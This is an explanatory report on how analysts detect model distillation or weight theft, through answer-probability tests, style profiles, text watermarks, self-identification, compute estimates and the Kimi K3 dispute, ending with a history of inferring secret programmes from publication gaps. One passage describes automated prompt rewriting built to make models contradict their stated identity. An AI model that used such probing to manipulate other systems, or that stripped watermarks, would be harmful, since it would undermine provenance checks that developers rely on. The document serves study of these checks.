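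Both companies had published their weights, so anyone could run a better test. Alibaba's licence allowed reuse with attribution, so the dispute was about whether Huawei had described its work honestly. If the original had been a closed American model, HonestAGI could not have calculated even its disputed correlation.

### Did the model learn from another model's answers?

Analysts detect distillation by looking for traces of the teacher in the student's behaviour. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers to about 200 questions from each possible teacher. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, they can calculate how probable those answers are under the suspect model and under an earlier version of it. If the developer trained the suspect on one teacher's answers, the probability of those answers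 should have increased more than that of the other teachers' answers.

Their test statistic is the margin:

δ = average gain for the top-ranked teacher − average gain for the runner-up

The null hypothesis is that δ is no larger than a threshold set using models whose teachers are known. Distillation is reported only if the null hypothesis is rejected on two separate sets of questions and both sets point to the same teacher.

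The researchers distilled 19 small models themselves. The true teacher ranked first for all of them, but only 13 passed the full test. They then removed the true teacher from the list to check whether the test would wrongly identify another model as the teacher. It made no false identifications when the data used to set the threshold included other students of the same teacher, and five in 19 when it did not. A real investigation of a new teacher is more like the second case. The test detected six of seven public models that others had trained on answers from DeepSeek's R1.

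The method depends heavily on the teacher's written reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, they identified the teacher in none of the seven cases. Many developers of closed models show customers only final answers or a summary of the reasoning.

Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to models whose history is unknown. OpenAI's o1 and an Alibaba model ranked near the top as possible teachers of DeepSeek's R1. R1 and the same Alibaba model ranked highest as possible teachers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, although the only earlier OpenAI model available for comparison was the very old GPT-2 XL. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the possible teachers may have learned from one another. OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distillation, helped fund the work and employs one of the six researchers.

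*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify which teacher a suspect model was distilled from, using only the models' answers. The method replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the model finds the answer" becomes article, noun, verb, article, noun. It then counts runs of three to five labels to build a profile of each possible teacher's writing. The suspect's distance from each profile means little by itself, because some teachers write much like all the others. The method therefore subtracts the average distance between that teacher and the other candidates, and divides by how much those distances vary. It identifies the closest teacher as the source only if the gap between that teacher and the runner-up reaches a set threshold.

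This method did well even after further training. Jang and colleagues tested 12 public models that other groups had developed from R1's students, ten of them without any more answers from R1, and traced all 12 to R1. But they always chose one of ten candidates as the source, and the only models without R1 training were two early Qwen versions, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often the method would make false accusations.

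Jang and colleagues tested their method on 19 newly distilled mathematics models and 19 more trained on conversations. With the true teacher present, they detected 18 of the mathematics models and 15 of the conversation models. With it removed, they made no false accusations in either group. Even if the 19 mathematics results were independent, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 15 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/19), at 95 per cent confidence). They are not fully independent, because the models share a few teachers and starting points. When Jang and colleagues ran Rawat's method on their own mathematics models, they counted three false accusations with a familiar teacher and ten with an unfamiliar one, which is worse than Rawat's team had found.

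Accuracy also fell sharply when the candidates included several models from the same family. Traces can also pass through an intermediate model. According to Fortune (2026), the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If K2.5 had acquired traits from Claude, Inkling might show them without Thinking Machines ever having used Claude. Jang and colleagues warn that their results are not conclusive evidence of a model's history, and that later training can erase the traces of an earlier teacher model.

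### Watermarks in text

A provider can make such traces easier to find by watermarking its model's text. In a common scheme, the provider's software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens, then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured tokens.

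*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that a model trained on watermarked text picks up a faint preference for the tokens the watermark favours. The test counts favoured tokens, and its null hypothesis is that the suspect model never trained on text with this watermark. Suppose the watermark favours a quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and a tester examines 10,000 tokens from the suspect, leaving out repeated phrases. Under the null hypothesis, about 2,500 of them would be favoured, with a standard deviation of 43. A count of 2,700 would be more than four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about twice in a million tests.

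With access to the suspect model's weights, Sander and colleagues obtained p-values below 10⁻⁵ when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked. The test is much better controlled than a comparison of style, but it works only if the provider was already watermarking its answers when the distiller collected them. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can also weaken the signal.

A watermark in text is evidence of distillation, not weight theft, because a thief copies the weights directly instead of training a model on the text. Developers can also place marks in the weights themselves, which could identify a stolen copy, although a thief may be able to remove some of them.

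### When a model calls itself Claude

The simplest evidence is a model's answer when a user asks what it is. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Sunbowen Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically with a program that repeatedly rewrites prompts to get a model to contradict its official identity. They counted the answers that identified it as another company's product, and also scored how closely models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. They concluded that most well-known models showed a high degree of distillation, except Claude, Google's Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao.

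The researchers had no set of similar models known to be undistilled, so nobody can say how often an undistilled model would give the same answers. A language model has no record of its own training, so when a user asks who made it, it produces a likely continuation of the conversation. Developers train it to give the right name, but an unusual question can lead it to give a different one.

Since 2023, people have posted a huge number of chatbot conversations online, many containing phrases such as "I am Claude, made by Anthropic". If a developer trains on a recent copy of the web, its training data will contain some of these conversations even if it never sent a request to Anthropic. In December 2023, users found that Gemini sometimes called itself Baidu's chatbot when they wrote to it in Chinese, but few people concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

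The software around a model can have the same effect. China-US Focus' *The Identity Crisis* (2026) lists compatibility with other companies' interfaces among common industry practices. A programming tool designed for Claude may send hidden instructions telling any model that receives them that it is Claude. A reseller may also pass a customer's questions to Claude while advertising a cheaper model.

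Kimi K2.5 became the best-known example when Moonshot released it in January 2026. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes K2.5's occasional claims to be Claude as a signal that it had trained on data from Anthropic. That may be right, but the data could have come from public web pages. An answer that repeated something Anthropic had never published and nobody had posted online would be much better evidence.

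### The accusations against Kimi K3

Six months later Moonshot faced a more serious accusation. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, it released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed world-class results on several benchmarks. Reuters' *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that the United States was finding "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models". MeriTalk, which covers government technology, adds that Bessent threatened sanctions for "IP theft" and that the administration would look into whether Chinese companies had stolen or distilled American models.

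Bessent did not name the models or describe the test. If he meant statistical watermarks in text, an American provider must have added them and checked for them with its key. That provider could publish a p-value without revealing the key. Bessent may instead have used "watermarks" loosely for similarities of style or for models calling themselves Claude. Tests based on these signs have false-positive rates that are much higher or unknown. Without knowing which he meant, an analyst can treat the statement only as a report that officials believe they have evidence.

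The next day, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios made a narrower claim. Reuters (2026) quotes him as writing, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. Fable was Anthropic's most advanced public model. According to DW, Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal system for large-scale distillation, switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection, and probably trained K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Comparing the two models' answers could not reveal these details, so they probably came from intelligence or company records. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already said in February, based on its access logs, that Moonshot was one of three Chinese companies behind more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

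Moonshot denied the accusation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said on 21 July that K3's improvement came from original architecture and that Moonshot had not distilled an existing model, according to a Chinese business newspaper (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). As examples, Huang gave a new method of adjusting weights during training, which was supposed to make 20 trillion tokens of data as useful as 40 trillion, and two changes to how K3 handles long texts and passes information between layers.

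If these techniques work as Huang described, they would explain some of the improvement. They don't rule out distillation, because a company can design a new architecture and still train it partly on another model's answers. But Huang had support from Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI. Although Ball strongly criticised K3's release, he said that distillation could not account for its performance.

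Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, defended the company by pointing to the release dates. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic post that Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." (The launch dates differ by a day or so, probably because of time zones.) This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, but a weaker one against what Kratsios wrote, because a company can add another model's answers in the last stage of training, which takes much less time. Moonshot might also have used older Claude models, or had access to Fable before its public release. Anyone who accuses Moonshot of using Fable in particular still has to explain how it collected enough of Fable's answers in the time available.

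Some of the experts Shen quotes objected that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs. That is relevant to whether distillation is theft, but not to whether it happened. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusation and argued that companies in both countries commonly distil models.

When the officials spoke, outsiders could query K3 only through Moonshot's service. Moonshot soon published the weights, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, noted on 27 July that seven providers already offered K3 through one marketplace. Outsiders could now try Rawat's method with an earlier Kimi model for comparison. Two sets of 200 answers from Fable, with each answer cut off at 2,048 tokens, would cost about $41 at Fable's price of $50 per million tokens. Running K3 would cost much more, because its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia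 H100 chips even at one byte each. The test might still fail if Anthropic hid Fable's full reasoning.

Jang's method would be easier to apply, since it needs only a model's answers. But it is less reliable at telling closely related models apart, and the dispute is partly about whether Moonshot used Fable or an older Claude model. A match with Claude's style would be much stronger evidence that Moonshot distilled some Claude model than that it distilled Fable.

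K3's published weights also let Anthropic check whether Moonshot copied Fable's. A company that had stolen a model would take a large risk by publishing weights that the victim could compare with its own. The American officials' detailed accusation was of distillation, not of copying weights.

### Who can run the tests

The tests need different materials, and outside analysts often lack some of them.

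| Test | What the tester needs | Who could test a suspected copy or student of a closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of weights | Both sets of weights | The American developer, if it can obtain the suspect's weights |
| Agreement between answers | Answers from both models and from unrelated ones | Any customer of both models |
| Gain in probability | The suspect's token probabilities, an earlier version of it, and the teacher's answers with reasoning | The American developer, or outsiders if the teacher's reasoning is visible |
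| Writing style | Answers from the suspect and the possible teachers | Any customer of the models |
| Watermark in text | The suspect's outputs, preferably its weights, and the secret key | The American developer, or somebody with its key |
| Self-identification | The suspect's answers | Anyone who can question it |

Therefore, only the victim can run the most reliable test for stolen weights. Outsiders lack the original weights even after an open-weight release of the suspect model. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that such a release can also leave a model's data and development history opaque.

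The American developer could run the comparison itself and publish the p-value. Zhu and colleagues' test does not require trust in the suspect model's owner, but readers would have to trust the developer, which has a commercial interest in the result. An independent auditor who compared the files on the developer's premises would be more convincing, but few developers would give an auditor access to their most valuable file without strong grounds for suspicion.

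If the thief took a model that its developer had never released, outsiders would not have its answers either. The only test in the table they could run on the suspect model would be self-identification, the weakest one. If the thief released only a model distilled from the stolen one, even the victim would have to rely on style, probabilities or a watermark.

### A model that nobody outside can question

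If a military laboratory keeps its model on a closed network, outsiders can't run any of these tests because they can't see the model's weights or outputs. Even the American developer, which has its own weights, has nothing to compare them with. Published benchmark scores wouldn't be enough to trace the model, because many unrelated models could reach the same scores.

A few complete answers would be more useful. Using five prompts, Jang and colleagues traced an average of 10.7 of their 12 R1 descendants when the prompts were mathematical and 11.7 when they were conversational. A paper, a demonstration or a leaked document might contain that many answers, and an analyst could put the same questions to other models. But the true source has to be among the models compared, and if it is unreleased, only its developer could include it. A match also would not show whether the laboratory had copied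 the weights or trained its own model on the source model's answers.

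## Can progress beyond a rival's computing power betray borrowed weights?

A laboratory can keep a model on a closed network where outsiders cannot query it, but training the model took chips, and chips need buildings, electricity and cooling. Some analysts therefore work from the hardware. They assume that a model's capability depends on how much compute its developer used for training, and how efficiently. If outsiders can estimate a rival's compute, a model far better than that estimate predicts needs further explanation, and borrowed weights are one possibility.

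Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but the link is loose. Since 2010 the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and capability has risen with it. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Outsiders can't measure this efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the model's performance. If a model is better than an analyst expected, the developer may have used stolen weights or may be more efficient than the analyst assumed.

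### Counting a rival's chips

The simplest way to estimate computing power is to multiply the number of chips by the performance of each. To compare different makes, analysts convert chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply output by performance and estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Peak speed is an imperfect guide because a chip may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

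Satellite images help to show where the chips went. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) summarises a study of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI published in November 2026. The researchers bought high-resolution images and counted the cooling units at each building. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of coolers indicate how much power the machines inside can use. The researchers left out one of the campus's three zones because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other two had four finished buildings, with an estimated capacity of 286 megawatts.

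Three of the four buildings were running by August. The clues included water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades are turning because a satellite camera records different colours a moment apart. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a page in its data-centre directory, also cites parked cars and assumes that servers fill about 76 per cent of the racks. The researchers concluded from Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months between sale and installation, that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

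Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even if the figure for Colossus 2 were exact, the range for Horinger would allow anything from 3 to 12 per cent. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger, but their search may have missed some, and one developer can use several sites.

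Analysts can see a data centre being built long before it starts running. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. The exact start of operations is harder to establish because analysts have images from only certain dates. One building was not fully running on 5 March 2026 but was running on 12 May, so they can date the change only to within ten weeks. The images also don't show whose model the chips are training, or whether they are training one.

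*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, presents satellite images as independent verification of other estimates. But its author worked on Epoch AI's data-centre project and used the project's data, so the two organisations' figures don't independently confirm each other.

A larger problem is compute that doesn't appear in a country's own sales figures or buildings. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At $40,000 each, that would be 75,000 chips, nearly enough to equal Horinger's computing power even if they were all H100s. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, American rules don't limit how much a customer may rent, and nobody has published the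 total.

Analysts can also check developers' claims about their hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If each chip were as fast as a 910C, the cluster would have about half of Horinger's computing power, so the claim is not absurd. But a company that had trained its model on smuggled Nvidia chips would have good reason to say it had used Chinese ones.

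### The arithmetic of one training run

When a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of training text, outsiders can estimate the compute without finding the chips. For each token, the computer multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

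DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters, and an analyst who put that figure into the formula would overestimate the compute 18-fold.

The operation count can be checked against the 2.66 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for the main training run on Nvidia's H800. Dividing the operations by that time gives about 340 trillion per second for each chip. This is a believable 17 per cent of the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek used for most of the work. If DeepSeek had invented one of the three figures, it would have had to adjust at least one of the others to match.

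With accurate inputs, the formula is probably right to within about a third for a single run. It omits some of the computation that relates distant words in long texts, and it doesn't cover failed runs, experiments or later training. Estimates for secretive developers are much less accurate. If an analyst could guess the active parameters only to within a factor of 1.5 and the tokens only to within a factor of two, the combined error could reach a factor of three either way, which for V3 would mean an estimate anywhere between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 9.9 × 10²⁴.

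If all the chips running at Horinger also achieved 17 per cent of their peak speed, they could repeat V3's main training run in about 33 hours. Huawei's chips would probably take longer in practice, but this one large Chinese site has far more compute than V3 required.

### The $5.6 million model

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million, based on a total of 2.79 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Any attempt to infer theft from a shortage of compute has to account for this figure. RAND had cited a cost of $78 million for GPT-4, 14 times as much, and V3 did better on most standard tests. An analyst in January 2025 could easily have concluded that DeepSeek must have stolen something.

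Ordinary progress could account for most of the difference. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, 28 months before DeepSeek released V3. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third every year, it would have fallen 13-fold in that time. Chips also became cheaper to use. DeepSeek's report excluded earlier research and experiments from the $5.6 million, so the full cost of creating V3 was higher.

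American agencies also objected in a September 2026 advisory that the figure excludes the cost of data acquired through "malicious distillation", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. That cost could be large. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese companies contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, that much text would cost $2.3 million to $6 million, similar to V3's whole reported training cost.

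But those exchanges are a poor guide to V3. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax. The agencies say DeepSeek's organised campaigns began in late 2024, when V3 was nearly finished, so the campaigns could hardly have supplied much of its 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. They could have supplied material for the last stage of training, where a small amount of good data has a large effect. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to train its later R1 model.

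The agencies object to V3's price, which doesn't affect the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek did use American models' answers, American companies had already covered part of the missing cost by paying for the compute to train those models. A distiller can therefore build a better model than its own computing power would lead one to expect, without having anybody's weights. DeepSeek published V3's weights, so American developers could compare them with their own, and none has publicly reported a match.

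### How far behind are Chinese models?

To judge whether a model is too good for its compute, analysts also need to measure its capabilities. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. From 2023 to about the beginning of 2026, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The top American score has since risen. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

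The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes its own measurements. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from the standards agency that houses CAISI, the evaluators used a method that psychologists designed for school exams. They gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chose the values that best fitted the results under this formula:

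probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted each model's ability into points, where every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

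Hacking tests produced similar results. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026) a week after Moonshot released K3. One test measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the leading American models. By October Moonshot had a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed similarly on three new cyber ranges, although Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June and has more capable models.

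Some measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to about January 2026 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| NIST | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
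| AISI | Open-weight and closed models on hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on hacking | 4 months between releases |

Estimates of the lag between Chinese and American models vary partly because of how it is measured. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 100 on 1 September, and American models scored 95 on 1 January and 105 on 1 June. The lag is eight months if measured from the weaker American model and three months if measured from the stronger. Interpolating between the two American scores gives a lag of five and a half months.

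Percentages can make the gap look smaller still, because a narrow lead in a score can take months to make up, particularly on a test where every model does well. On an American mathematics exam in CAISI's results, V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. Stanford University's AI Index report, quoted in Business Today (2026), concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because the best American model led by 2.7 per cent in March.

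### Is the gap too small?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the choice of measurement. Bogaart and colleagues put 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which gives China about a seventh (14 per cent) of the American total. If the compute used in the leaders' training runs keeps growing 4.1-fold a year, and the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a developer eight months behind has to match a run that used 39 per cent of the leader's current compute. It can now do so with 48 per cent of that amount, or about 19 per cent of the leader's current compute, which is only a little more than a seventh.

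A developer four months behind would need 43 per cent, about three times China's share. Given China's chips, one would therefore expect a lag of roughly eight months, and a four-month lag is better than expected. Even a four-month lag may not be suspicious, because national totals don't show how much compute goes into one training run. A Chinese developer might concentrate its chips on a single model while its American rivals use most of theirs to serve customers.

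Some of the apparent success may also come from the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier, not eight. It did much worse on tests that its developers could not have seen, scoring 44 per cent on one private programming test, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to public benchmarks, or it may have reported the ones that suited it. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

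This pattern is evidence against copied weights. A copy of a leading American model would score about the same as the original on both private and public tests, because it would be the same model. K3's low score for hacking is also evidence against copying. A thief could make a copy worse by compressing it or training it badly, but would have little reason to.

Distillation is a better explanation for a model that does well on familiar problems and less well on new ones, but Reuters' sources disagreed in November about how much it contributes. An American official who knew about July talks in Chengdu, where American officials had raised distillation with Chinese regulators, called it the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne. All three were anonymous.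 The official's government, which was tightening its chip controls, had an interest in blaming distillation, and people close to the developers had an interest in crediting their engineers.

CNAS notes that a proper test of distillation's contribution would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. No outsider has the model or the data. Wildeford and Bearman want sanctions on the distillers but accept that the amount of capability transferred is "unclear and disputed", because another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's own training. The two sides could both be right, since better engineering helps a developer get more out of distilled data.

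Smuggled and rented chips can also explain a small gap, because they give the rival more compute than the analyst thought it had. Distillation, better algorithms and hidden chips can occur together. An analyst would have to show that these were not enough to explain a small gap before treating it as evidence of stolen weights, and nobody has measured any of them well enough to do that.

### A capable model with no training run

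Comparing compute with capability might work better for detecting a thief that only wants to use a model. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, since the computer doesn't have to work out any adjustments to the weights. For V3 that is 74 billion operations per token. V3's main training run used as many operations as the finished model would need to process 44 trillion tokens. An intelligence agency that processed a billion tokens a day would take about 120 years to process that many.

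A leading model of four terabytes would fill the memory of 50 H100 chips, and 100 chips would leave room for the text it was processing. At Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, 100 H100s would draw about 0.2 megawatts. They would fit in an ordinary server room, and nobody could pick them out in a satellite image. Epoch AI's range for Horinger's computing capacity is about 105,000 H100-equivalents wide, roughly a thousand times the capacity of those 100 chips. Running thousands of copies at once would require a data centre, but from above it would look like one that served a popular chatbot.

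The theft might therefore show up as use of a capable model with no matching training run. Outsiders would have to observe the use, perhaps in a series of skilled cyberattacks, and establish that the user had not trained such a model. The second task is close to impossible in China. DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 chips, about 2 per cent of the number at Horinger. A run 30 times as large would occupy all the working buildings there for about six weeks, but outsiders could not distinguish it from ordinary work by watching the fans.

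Analysts can more easily rule out a training run in a country with few chips. Wildeford and Bearman write that sanctions have cut Russia off from developing frontier models independently, and that its military developers adapt Chinese open-weight models instead. If Russian hackers suddenly showed skills that matched those of the best American models, few analysts would believe that Russia had trained its own model to provide them.

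Analysts would still have to rule out that the hackers had downloaded an open-weight model. Bogaart and colleagues describe an Epoch AI experiment in which GLM 5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Analysts would therefore need to catch the hackers doing something that no open-weight model could do. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, a newly stolen model would stand out for only about that long.

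## What can be learned when publication stops or records are hidden?

A state with something to hide can tell its researchers to stop publishing, and it can take its records offline. Analysts sometimes treat the resulting gap as evidence. In the best-known case, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, and inferred that the United States had a secret atomic bomb programme.

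### The missing fission papers

In 1940 Flyorov and a colleague had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger. He joined the army after Germany invaded in June 1941, but he kept up with the journals when he could. Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Flyorov noticed the lack of fission papers in British and German journals as well as American ones.

Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), traces the American silence on fission to the physicists themselves. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade American, British and French laboratories to withhold their results, but failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. When war began that September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans did not. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper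 that came close to revealing how to make plutonium, and physicists, including some in Britain, protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publication, and within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. Smyth, in the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates Breit's proposal to April rather than June, but both accounts indicate that open publication on fission had ended in America by the summer of 1940.

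The American government had no part in this censorship, and its uranium committee did very little that year. President Roosevelt did not authorize his scientists to explore a bomb until October 1941. Flyorov's conclusion was therefore right in 1942, but an analyst who drew it from the same silence in the autumn of 1940 would have been wrong.

The physicist Rudolf Peierls, writing in The New York Review of Books (1995), dates Flyorov's letter to Stalin to April 1942, nearly two years after the American papers stopped. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) repeats the popular story that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. Historians are more doubtful. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the letter, and Shamberg concludes that it wasn't decisive. But the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*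 cites Sergei Kaftanov, the government's representative for science, who recalled Flyorov's letters as one of the essential factors in the decision.

Moscow already had much better information. In September 1941 an agent in London reported on a British meeting that had judged a bomb possible within two years. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview*, the historian explains that Moscow received the MAUD report, in which British scientists set out how to make a bomb, the following month. Shamberg names the London agent as Donald Maclean, while Holloway names John Cairncross as the source of the MAUD report. If both accounts concern the same leak, Cairncross is the likelier source, because he worked for Lord Hankey, who chaired the September meeting. By 10 March 1942 Lavrenti Beria's secret police had summarised the British work in a letter to Stalin.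 On 28 September Stalin ordered scientists to resume uranium research.

Leonid Kvasnikov, who ran the scientific section of Soviet foreign intelligence, also noticed that journals had stopped publishing articles on uranium, and he made better use of the gap. He treated it as a lead and asked his officers in four countries to find the laboratories involved. Agents then supplied the information that the missing papers would have contained.

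Those papers contained much that nobody could have guessed from their absence. In 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and agreed not to publish the measurement. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy hydrogen, but never got enough of it.

### When silence means something

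A gap in publication is informative if the analyst knows how often a group normally publishes, can rule out most innocent reasons for a drop, and can tell when the gap began. The normal rate was easy to estimate for fission research. A January 1940 review article cited nearly 100 papers from the previous twelve months, or about eight a month, so even one month without a paper would have been remarkable.

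Innocent reasons for a drop in publication were harder to rule out. During the war, TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because physicists were doing so little research that wasn't secret. Much of the missing work had nothing to do with fission. Soviet fission research stopped in 1941, when physicists such as Igor Kurchatov, who later led the bomb project, went to protect ships from magnetic mines. The Soviet Union had no bomb programme that winter, but an American counting its papers would have seen much the same silence as Flyorov did.

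Scientists also keep quiet to protect their lead over rivals. In January 1939 Szilard learned the contents of a telegram that a secretary at Columbia University had opened by mistake. It described Joliot's experiments as secret, and Szilard concluded that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot did soon work on fission, but Weart found that he had not started when the telegram's recipient left Paris, so the telegram may have referred to something else.

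Chance can produce gaps too. Suppose a research group normally publishes four papers a quarter and then publishes none. If papers appear independently of one another at a steady average rate, they form what statisticians call a Poisson process. With an average of λ papers a quarter, the probability of exactly k papers is:

P(k) = λᵏ e^−λ / k!

For λ = 4 and k = 0, this probability is e⁻⁴, or about 1.8 per cent. An analyst who was already watching this group for a reason would be right to take an interest.

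The same result is much weaker evidence if the analyst found the group by searching through many. Among 300 such groups, chance alone would leave five or six with an empty quarter (300 × 0.018 ≈ 5.5), and the probability of at least one is above 99 per cent. Over a year, the search would produce about 22 empty quarters, each of which would look suspicious on its own.

The analyst can reduce false alarms by waiting for a longer gap, but this delays detection. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among the 300 groups to about 5 per cent, each group's gap has to be less likely than 0.05 / 300, or one in 6,000. A gap becomes that unlikely once the group would normally have published 8.7 papers, since e⁻⁸·⁷ is about 1/6,000. At four papers a quarter, that takes six and a half months.

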